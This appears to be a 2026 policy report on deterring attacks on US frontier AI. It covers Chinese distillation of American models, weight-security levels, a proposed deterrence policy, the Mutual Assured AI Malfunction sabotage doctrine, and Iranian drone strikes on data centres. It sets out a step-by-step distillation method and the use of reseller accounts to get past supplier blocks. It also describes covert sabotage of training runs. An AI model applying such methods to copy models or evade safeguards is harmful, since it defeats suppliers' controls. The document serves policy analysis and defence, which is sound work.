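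Making the company liable for the whole social loss would in theory solve the problem, because it would then choose to spend $6.07 million. But the damage could exceed everything the company owned, and a court would struggle to trace a later attack to one stolen copy. A binding security standard is more practical. Leading AI companies are large and can hire skilled defenders, so they can bear much more of the cost than a small water utility can. The standard would also keep a careful company from falling behind domestic competitors that spent less, although it wouldn't bind foreign ones.

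Public money makes more sense for protection that a company needs only because a state is trying to steal from it. A government should pay for its own intelligence on foreign hackers and for operations against them, which companies can't lawfully carry out. It could also subsidise the most expensive safeguards if inspectors checked the results. Without inspections, a company could take the subsidy and cut its own spending by the same amount. Inspectors could measure AI companies against the security levels proposed for them.

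Suppliers may need the help more than the AI companies do. CISA warned that Volt Typhoon could use its access to tamper with the heating and cooling of server rooms. The contractor that maintains a data centre's cooling might lose less than $2 million from a breach, and in the worked example a company with losses that small would spend nothing on extra security.

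## Distillation of US models: the cyber response applied to AI

A company can copy much of what another company's model can do by training its own model on that model's answers. This is called distillation, and it doesn't require stealing the model's weights. In 2026 American AI companies and the US government responded to Chinese distillation much as they had to Chinese hacking, with public accusations, shared warnings and technical blocks. But the government has apparently not punished any company for distillation.

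### Copying a model through its interface

A customer's program reaches a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which takes in text and sends text back. The weights stay on the supplier's servers throughout. A developer that wants to copy an ability such as programming can do it in four steps:

1. It writes tens of thousands of prompts that exercise the ability.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies.
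3. It throws out replies that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains its own model, the student, on the rest. For each prompt x and saved reply y, training adjusts the student's weights to raise p(y | x), the probability that the student would give that reply.

Replies that show how the teacher reached its answer are especially useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese company DeepSeek that asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Such grades can be used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

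The student model has its own weights and may be good at the tasks it was trained on but poor at everything else. Someone who steals the teacher's weights gets the whole model in one successful theft, whereas a distiller has to send a great many requests, which gives the supplier many chances to notice. The distiller also has to start again whenever the supplier releases a better model. Distillation should therefore be easier to interrupt than weight theft.

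### Closer to a breach of terms than a break-in

Volt Typhoon's hackers had to break into networks, whereas a distiller opens an account and gets the same answers as any other customer. The distiller's offence is to give a false identity and use the answers in ways the supplier forbids. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Chinese developers buy access from resellers whose accounts hide the real customer. In a joint advisory (2026), the US government's fullest account of the practice, the NSA, CISA and the FBI call this unauthorised access, but the rules they accuse the Chinese companies of breaking are the suppliers' terms of use.

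That makes the legal position less certain than it is for hacking. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that charges under the main anti-hacking law might fit, because the accounts were fraudulent. It expresses more doubt that a model's outputs can be trade secrets. The supplier gives those outputs to every paying customer, which counts against the claim. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, recommends that Congress settle the question by treating the campaigns as trade secret theft, which would allow sanctions under a 2022 law.

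China's 2015 promise not to conduct or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property would also be hard to invoke, because the three agencies say only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, not that it supported them.

### From company disclosures to a government advisory

Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. In February 2026, three American developers publicly reported attempts to copy their models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's staff had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used outside routing services to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Google described similar attempts to copy its Gemini models.

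Anthropic gave the most detail, reporting about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic traced accounts to Moonshot partly by matching details in the requests to the public profiles of its senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

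The White House replied on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, the head of its science and technology office. He wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as ASIS International reports, and promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices. He said the administration would "explore a range of measures" for punishment. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) mocked the administration for promising to explore measures but not taking any.

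Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June, starting the day before the memorandum and continuing for six weeks after it. Alibaba's operators allegedly used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, or about 640,000 a day. If every account was active throughout, each averaged only about 26 exchanges a day. A busy programmer could send that many, so a supplier has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of near-identical prompts.

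Congress had meanwhile started work on a law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on 22 April. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify the companies behind the campaigns and the networks that supply their accounts. It would publish a list of attackers, and an interagency committee would vote on adding them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. American exporters need a licence to supply anyone on it. The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze the attackers' assets.

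Just Security defends that discretion because a president who can postpone sanctions has something to bargain with. The disadvantage is that r, the chance of a response, would still depend on the president's other dealings with China.

The bill does not appear to have had a vote of its own since April. Its supporters could still try to attach it to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

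In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable model to build Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he did not explain how the government knew. In the joint advisory that followed in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

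The advisory is more specific than anything the government had published before, but parts of it are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which may explain some of the mismatch. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for others to build on. These mistakes suggest that the lists were compiled carelessly, but they don't clear either company.

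### Accusation without a penalty

Most of these steps have a counterpart in the earlier response to hacking:

| Step against distillation | Cyber counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosures, February 2026 | Mandiant's report on APT1 | Evidence that outsiders can check |
| White House memorandum, April | The 2014 antitrust statement and the 2015 information-sharing law | Clear legal protection for companies that share |
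| Model theft bill, April | The 2015 executive order on cyber sanctions | Passage by Congress |
| Joint advisory, September | Public warnings about Volt Typhoon | A finding that the Chinese state directed the campaigns |
| No charges or sanctions for distillation | The 2014 charges against five Chinese officers | The penalty itself |

The response to distillation is therefore roughly where the response to APT1 was in 2013, when the accusation was public but nobody had been punished. The government does not need a new law to go further. According to Just Security, the 2015 sanctions order might already cover distillation. An Entity List designation requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens national security or foreign policy interests.

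The government has acted against some of the six companies, but apparently never for distillation:

- In January 2025 it put Z.AI, then better known as Zhipu, on the Entity List for helping to modernise China's military.
- In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, which bars it from American defence contracts, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026).
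- In November the Commerce Department put an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore on the Entity List over suspected diversion of AI chips to China, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports.

An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times welcomed the news as a sign of steadier relations. The administration had shelved sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon for much the same reason.

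Z.AI's case also raises doubts about how much a designation would achieve. The company had been on the Entity List for more than a year when, according to the advisory, it distilled billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from GPT-5.5. The Entity List restricts exports to a company, and Z.AI could apparently still get answers from American models. Since Z.AI is already listed, the threat of listing can no longer deter it.

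### Blocked accounts

American developers have done more than the government to make distillation difficult. Anthropic built classifiers to detect distillation in its traffic and tightened identity checks on the education, security research and start-up accounts that fraudsters used most. The joint advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity. It also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that they train on worse data.

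In the inequality, blocking accounts lowers s, identity checks raise C, and altered answers reduce B. Altered answers deter distillers only if they know about them, because a company that doesn't notice will carry on and end up with a worse model. Distillers who know that any reply may be spoiled have to check everything they collect, and according to the advisory they already run such checks. Honest customers who are given altered answers by mistake may never find out, whereas they can complain if their accounts are wrongly blocked.

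Some evidence suggests that the blocks have worked. In late November, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month but missed the date. One of the sources partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Someone familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed the company's work too.

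But according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. The same source said Google's and Meta's latest releases had made their models attractive substitutes.

Partial blocking moves distillers to other models. In the starting case, with s at 0.5, B at 100, C at 10 and no expected punishment, distilling the best model is worth +40. If its supplier cuts s to 0.05, the value falls to −5, and a distiller with no alternative would stop. But if a slightly weaker model with a B of 80 is still as easy to copy as before, switching to it is worth +30. The distiller then loses only a quarter of its gain, even though the first supplier is almost completely protected. Suppliers would have to raise their defences together to do much better, which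 is why legal doubts about sharing warnings matter.

### Rationed chips

The government's strongest measure restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required suppliers to get an export licence before providing such chips to a data centre outside the United States if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024, so the rule leaves very little computing power for training a frontier model.

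Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents computing power abroad. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. That would push its next flagship, Kimi K4, to around mid-2027. It has been trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips.

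If the sources are right, safeguards have already delayed GLM-5.5, while most of the chip rule's effect is still a forecast. The rule was only a week old when Reuters reported that the model was late, so it can hardly have caused much of the delay. Safeguards are the better explanation, though the source called them only part of the cause. Z.AI hoped at the time to finish the model by the end of the year, but the source said the chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

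Both measures reduce what Chinese developers can do. Deterrence would mean that a company that could still profit from distilling chose not to because of the possible consequences. The chip rule can't deter distillation in this way, because it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil, and Moonshot would not get its computing power back by stopping.

The rule may even make distillation more attractive. Copying an ability usually takes less computing power than developing it independently, so a company that is short of chips has more to gain from copying. Anthropic argues that restricting chips restricts distillation, because companies need advanced chips to distil on a large scale. That is true of training the student model.

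Nothing public suggests that any of the six has chosen to stop. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February and more than 23 million in September. The second figure may reflect better detection or a longer period, so it doesn't prove that Moonshot increased its efforts after the White House memorandum, but it is hard to reconcile with the memorandum having deterred the company. A fall in attempts at every supplier, including those with weak safeguards, would be much better evidence of deterrence than a late release.

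### How far to trust the accusations

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory on 9 September. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic and Kratsios both agree with the ministry about the technique, and they are right, since developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But the technique's ordinary use doesn't answer the accusation about fake accounts.

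The distinction is still difficult to write into law. In October, two House members proposed that NIST, a federal standards agency, draft voluntary guidance against distillation attacks by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

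How much distillation contributes to Chinese models is also uncertain. Before the advisory, Just Security acknowledged that the public record did not show how central it was to any particular company. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so even billions of tokens of copied answers are a small share. But a small share can matter a lot. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that training much smaller models on about 800,000 selected examples produced with its R1 model made them far better at reasoning.

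The delay at Z.AI is some of the best evidence that distillation matters, because the information comes from people who know the company rather than from its American competitors. But in November Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three times the size. If so, engineering can make up for some of what the company lost to the safeguards.

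American developers have a commercial interest in the dispute. The companies they accuse sell similar products for less, and Moonshot advertises Kimi K3 as close to the frontier at a lower price. Anthropic also argues that China's rapid progress came partly from copying and so doesn't show that chip controls failed. That may be correct, but Anthropic has long supported the controls and so has an interest in that conclusion.

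The accusers are also open to a charge of hypocrisy. They trained their own models largely on other people's work from the internet, and many of those people are suing them. This does not excuse a Chinese company that lies about its identity, but it makes a norm against distillation harder to establish, because other countries may not think less of Moonshot for copying from companies that they believe copied others.

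The number of fake accounts may overstate what the Chinese developers did themselves. Uren describes a grey market in which resellers create accounts in bulk and sell access to students, professors and programmers, often at 70 to 90% below the official price. Some resellers record their customers' questions and the answers and sell them to AI companies. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. A Chinese developer could therefore train on Claude's answers without opening an account, and if it stopped doing so, the resellers would still have many other customers.

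### The price of sanctions

Uren doubts that Washington has enough leverage to break up this market, but he thinks action against specific companies is more promising. Alibaba, for example, has a New York stock listing and does business in the United States. It has much more to lose than the contractor that the Treasury sanctioned over Salt Typhoon, so P would be larger.

Sanctions would also hurt the United States. According to Just Security, American cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to a listed developer. Full blocking sanctions could also disrupt payments and hosting, and would raise hard questions for American firms whose products use Chinese open models. Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths again.

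Just Security proposes to limit these costs by escalating in phases. The government would begin by adding the developers to the Entity List, then bar American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training, and sanction the executives and resellers involved. It would block the developers completely only if they continued. Of these targets, resellers are the ones the United States can punish with the least harm to itself, but they are also the easiest to replace.

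Each phase would come with conditions for lifting it, such as a commitment to stop that the United States could verify. These conditions are the most useful part of the proposal because they give a company something to gain by stopping. Verification would be difficult, though, because an American supplier could check for suspicious accounts but could not easily tell whether the company was buying saved answers from a reseller.

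## Two proposals for deterring attacks on frontier AI

The sanctions proposed against Chinese developers would punish copying after it had happened. A threat deters better if the attacker knows about it beforehand. The United States has not said what it would do if a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights or wrecked the data centre running the model, and some security specialists want it to declare a policy. A rival proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, starts from the premise that the most ambitious AI projects are a danger that other states will want to stop. It would use those states' threats of sabotage to promote stability.

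### A declared American policy

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society about what would do most to secure AI. The specialists put a national deterrence strategy among the ten most important measures. Several of the paper's writers work for Irregular, a company that tests AI developers' security. Irregular has less to gain from a deterrence strategy, which is mainly work for officials, than from the paper's calls for more testing and auditing.

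Gekker and colleagues see private ownership as part of the problem. An attack on a military base is plainly an attack on the United States, but frontier models belong to companies that the US government has not clearly committed to protect. A foreign government could reasonably decide that stealing from these companies is an acceptable risk. In the inequality, r is low, and nobody outside the US government can tell how low it is.

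Under the proposed strategy, officials would write a detailed, mostly classified framework to guide their decisions after an attack. They would then publish a short, deliberately less specific statement to influence what attackers expect. A full public list of responses would show attackers how far they could go before the penalty became serious, and it could commit the government to a response that didn't fit the case. The internal framework would still make responses more consistent. If one had existed in 2014, officials would at least have had to explain to each other why the attacks on Sony and Sands deserved such different responses.

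The framework would match the response to the act. Gekker and colleagues distinguish theft of weights, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks through suppliers and coercion of staff. They mention sanctions and diplomatic consequences as possible responses, but leave it to later research to decide which response fits which act. A government might, for example, expel diplomats if their country's intelligence service threatened an engineer's relatives to get a password, and impose sanctions on the service if it copied the weights. It would probably consider force only for sabotage that killed people, which could cross the armed attack threshold.

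The strategy would also have to settle how the government acts when the accused state denies responsibility. Gekker and colleagues think American agencies usually identify the attacker in major cases but often can't prove it in public. If officials decided beforehand how confident they needed to be before acting, a denial would be less likely to delay the response.

A declaration still depends on the government's willingness to act on it. A public commitment would have made shelving the Salt Typhoon sanctions more embarrassing for the Trump administration, but would not have prevented it. No office has the job of writing an AI deterrence policy, and at least five departments and agencies would have to agree on one.

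### Whether naming an asset marks it as a target

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that if the government calls AI systems strategic assets, it may advertise both their value and their weakness. The inequality gives a rough idea of when this would matter. In the starting case, a declaration that raised r from 0.1 to 0.3 would stop the attack by lowering the attacker's expected gain from +24 to −8. The attack would become worthwhile again if the declaration also convinced the attacker that the prize was worth more than 116 instead of 100. If nobody believed the declaration, r would stay at 0.1, and raising the prize to 116 would increase the attacker's expected gain to +32.

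The objection is therefore weak unless the threat is empty, because foreign governments already know that frontier models are valuable. In 2024, before any deterrence policy existed, American intelligence agencies listed AI as a priority target for foreign spies. Iran also didn't need the US government to identify targets for it in the war that began in February 2026. The Intercept (2026) reports that sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others appeared on a list of "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

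Naming some companies and not others would be riskier. Attackers would infer from a list of protected developers that attacks on smaller developers, chip suppliers and data centre maintenance contractors were less likely to bring a response. In its public statement, the government could avoid this by describing the acts it will punish and not naming potential victims.

### Five levels of security

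Even with a believable threat, the company would still need very good security to protect a very valuable model. When the prize is worth 1,000, tripling r only raises the highest chance of success the defender can allow an attacker from 2.6% to 5.8%.

RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of it in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*:

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop |
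|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies on their standard operations |
| SL5 | The very best of those agencies on their top-priority operations |

RAND is less confident about the highest level, defining SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations.

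*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which is one writer's judgment and not the result of an inspection. Anthropic has taken some steps towards SL4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting how fast data can leave its network. The speed limit helps because model weights are large files. Copying one terabyte of weights at one megabyte a second would take more than eleven days, which would give the company time to notice.

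But in April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders, so the essay's estimate may be generous. The essay's main proposal is to start with the riskiest models that companies use internally, such as versions without safeguards, which would be cheaper than raising a whole company to SL4 at once.

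### Who sets the standard, and who pays

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares American security rules in several industries. Industry groups wrote the rules for card payments and the power grid, where one careless firm could harm all the others. The government wrote them for nuclear and chemical plants, where an attack could harm the public, and for contractors who handle government secrets. A frontier developer is more like a chemical plant than a card network, because outsiders would suffer much of the harm from a theft.

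Voluntary rules have a poor record. Some electricity companies didn't fully follow the grid's voluntary standards, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The Pentagon let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until auditors checked a sample in 2019 and found basic measures missing, including multi-factor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment.

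Compulsory rules can fail too if the regulator is weak. The office that enforces privacy rules for health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. Its counterpart for chemical plants lost its legal authority in 2023 when its statute expired.

For AI, Mitch and colleagues describe four options:

- a law that sets security standards, with inspections and fines
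- security conditions for developers that sell to the federal government
- certification by an industry body
- voluntary cooperation with no common standard

They think the law would protect best against foreign states and also cost the industry the most. They had little data on how secure companies became under each existing regime, so they based this ranking on judgment.

The regulated company generally pays to comply, but nuclear regulation limits which attacks the company must defend against, a precedent that matters for AI. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. But under its *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), operators don't have to design their plants to withstand attack by "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. The regulator has also left active defence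 against airborne threats to federal bodies such as the military, according to World Nuclear News.

SL4 and SL5 would therefore require more of an AI company than the government requires of a nuclear plant. The reason is that the air force can watch for aircraft approaching a reactor, while spies who copy weights work inside the company's network, where the company is best placed to see them. If AI followed the nuclear rule exactly, companies would stop at SL3 and nobody would guard the weights against states. A fairer adaptation would require the higher levels and have the government pay part of the extra cost.

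### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, approach the problem from the attacker's side. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems about to give a rival overwhelming power, and they call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their argument runs as follows:

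1. A state believes that a rival is close to superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.
2. If the rival keeps control of it, the rival could develop weapons that cancel out other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. Either outcome threatens the state's survival.
3. The state therefore spies on the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think that at most AI companies an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough.
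4. It prepares to disable the project if necessary. The developer can't fully prevent this. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, while underground ones would take three to five times as long to build and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.
5. The rival expects sabotage and holds back.
6. Both sides then have a reason to accept inspections, which would show that their ordinary AI work is harmless.

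Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so it is a form of denial directed at the developer.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, so that each side can recognise how serious a step is. The last column adds what a company would probably notice:

| Step | Examples | What the company would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading staff messages | Perhaps nothing |
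| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | A disappointing model or unreliable equipment |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre or its power plant | A sudden stoppage with signs of an attack |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant | Destroyed buildings and possibly casualties |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | A war |

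They also recommend building data centres far from cities, keeping AI chips away from reckless states, and agreeing not to fortify AI projects. They model the last of these on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, report an objection from the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, who doubt that sabotage would hurt a state enough to deter it. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, they argue, so it may as well try.

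The objection can be put more exactly. Suppose a project costs K, success is worth V, and rivals have a chance m of disabling it in time. The state goes ahead if

(1 − m)V − K > 0

If V is 1,000 and K is 100, rivals can deter the project only if they have more than a 90% chance of stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if the race continues, because the developer has to spend money protecting itself and may choose less alarming methods. If protection raised K to 300, a chance above 70% would be enough. But protection would presumably also reduce the rivals' chance of stopping the project, so the project might be no easier to deter.

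Other critics say that MAIM has no clear threshold for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose using an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, as the threshold. They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. The United States has hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack, and nobody has taken down its power grid. That example is weak evidence for the same reason that Volt Typhoon's restraint is. Outsiders would also struggle to tell when a company had crossed the proposed threshold, since it could hand its research over to AI gradually. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier threshold.

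A state that can't see a rival's progress clearly might overestimate it and attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja say this risk exists in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right that the race creates the risk, but a policy of readiness to sabotage makes each mistake more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count preventive war among the main risks of such a race, although they think carefully designed deterrence might be a safer alternative.

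Covert sabotage is also a poor way to communicate. Hendrycks and colleagues favour attacks that leave few signs, partly because training runs often go wrong without interference. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can themselves serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. But a company that blames its own engineers for a failed run won't get that warning.

MAIM also depends on AI projects staying concentrated in a few very large sites. If developers could train a frontier model across many smaller sites, a rival would have to find and disable most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence might have to rely more on inspections if AI development needs less computing power or fewer large sites.

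The most serious problem arises if companies become good at stopping hackers, because a frightened rival would lose the lower steps of the ladder and have to choose between accepting the project and bombing it. It might even strike before the new defences were ready. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate reveals its hostile intentions. But companies also improve their security to keep out criminals and commercial spies, and a rival could easily mistake this for preparation to dominate the world.

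### Drones over the Gulf

In March 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centres, which no state was known to have done deliberately before, according to *Clouds of war* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran on 28 February. The next day Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon confirmed the damage. The attacks interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps, Fortune (2026) reports.

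Iran struck an Amazon site in Bahrain again on 1 April, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). In September Amazon said it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Each region spreads its data centres across several zones so that it can survive losing one, but the damage in Bahrain affected too many zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. Keeping copies in other countries therefore helped, but spreading them within one small country did not protect them enough.

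Iranian media said the aim of the attack in Bahrain was to identify the data centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains why that aim would not justify an attack. A data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. The attacker has to establish this beforehand and treat the building as civilian if in doubt. The test is how the military uses the particular building, so Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon don't settle the question. There is no public evidence that any armed force was using these data centres.

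An AI company that sells to the military can therefore put its other customers at risk. Under the American and Israeli reading of the law, if a building serves both soldiers and civilians, the whole building is a military target. The Red Cross thinks an attacker must still weigh the harm to the civilian part.

The strikes support one premise of MAIM, that a state will attack private data centres and that their owners can't stop it. UNIDIR notes that companies build data centres for commercial use, prepare them for hackers and natural disasters, and can't easily hide them or cheaply protect them from military attack. But Iran was already at war, and nothing public suggests that it was trying to stop a frontier AI project. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, interprets the strikes as an attempt to restore Iran's deterrence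 by making America's Gulf allies suffer. The strikes did not make Amazon leave. It is replacing equipment in the UAE and says it will stay in Bahrain. MAIM might eventually require a state to bomb a data centre in peacetime, which would start a conflict over a danger that might not yet be imminent.

The attacks also expose a gap in the idea of a declared policy, because Amazon is American but its data centres were in other countries. The US government would have to decide whether its promise covered every American-owned site, including those in countries an enemy could reach more easily than the United States.

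### What the company would have to accept

Amazon had no part in the decision to bomb Iran, but it lost buildings because of the war. Leeds Beckett University (2026) asks whether investment treaties might entitle Amazon to compensation. Insurance may not cover the losses, since a drone strike is much more clearly a "warlike action" than the malware that hit Merck.

Under a declared policy, an AI company would face a similar risk. If Washington threatened sanctions, a rival that wanted to test the threat would do so by targeting the company's network or staff. The company would at least have a better chance of an official response. Gekker and colleagues want the policy to say what companies must do and what help they can expect. A duty to report thefts would be essential, because a company that feared for its share price could otherwise keep quiet about them.

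MAIM offers the company much less. If the United States threatened a Chinese project, China could make the same threat against an American company, making it a target in a dispute between governments. The company might also provoke the threat itself. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier developers plan to automate AI research, and Beijing could interpret one company's research plan as an American bid for dominance even if no official had ordered it.

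A government's promise of restraint might not bind the company either. If the American and Chinese governments agreed that nobody would let AI do AI research unsupervised, an American developer could continue until a law stopped it, and would have good reason to if it suspected its competitors of doing the same. During the Cold War, the American government could keep a promise not to build missile defences by not buying them, but to keep a promise not to fortify AI projects, it would have to persuade companies to leave themselves open to foreign sabotage, against the wishes of their customers and shareholders.

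A rival would also struggle to check whether a company had repaired a flaw in its network. Satellites could photograph a missile defence site, but outsiders can't see such a repair. The company couldn't prove that the flaw remained without revealing it, and someone would then exploit or repair it.

The two proposals therefore imply different levels of security. A declared policy works best with companies at SL4 or SL5. MAIM fits SL3, roughly the companies' current level, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep weights away from terrorists and criminals while leaving projects vulnerable to states. Each government would prefer its own companies at SL5 and its rival's at SL3, so neither has much reason to keep its own at SL3.

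The conflict is smaller if companies treat theft and sabotage separately. A company could guard its weights closely and still depend on cooling equipment and power lines that a foreign state could disable. But the defences around the weights would also shut out the spies who are supposed to tell a rival that the project is harmless, so inspections would have to begin before the companies became secure. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that report only whether a project is keeping to the rules. They call this idea "speculative but increasingly plausible", and it would still require American companies to let the inspectors in.

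## Anthropic and Washington: when the state sees the company as the risk

Both proposals assume that a government wants to protect its own AI companies. In 2026 the US government treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and as a partner in cyber defence, sometimes in the same month. Anthropic owns a capability that the government wants both to use and to limit, so the company's choices affect which threats the United States can make and how well it can defend itself.

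### Two forbidden uses

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the relationship broke down. The military's terms of use, which were looser than the public's, allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

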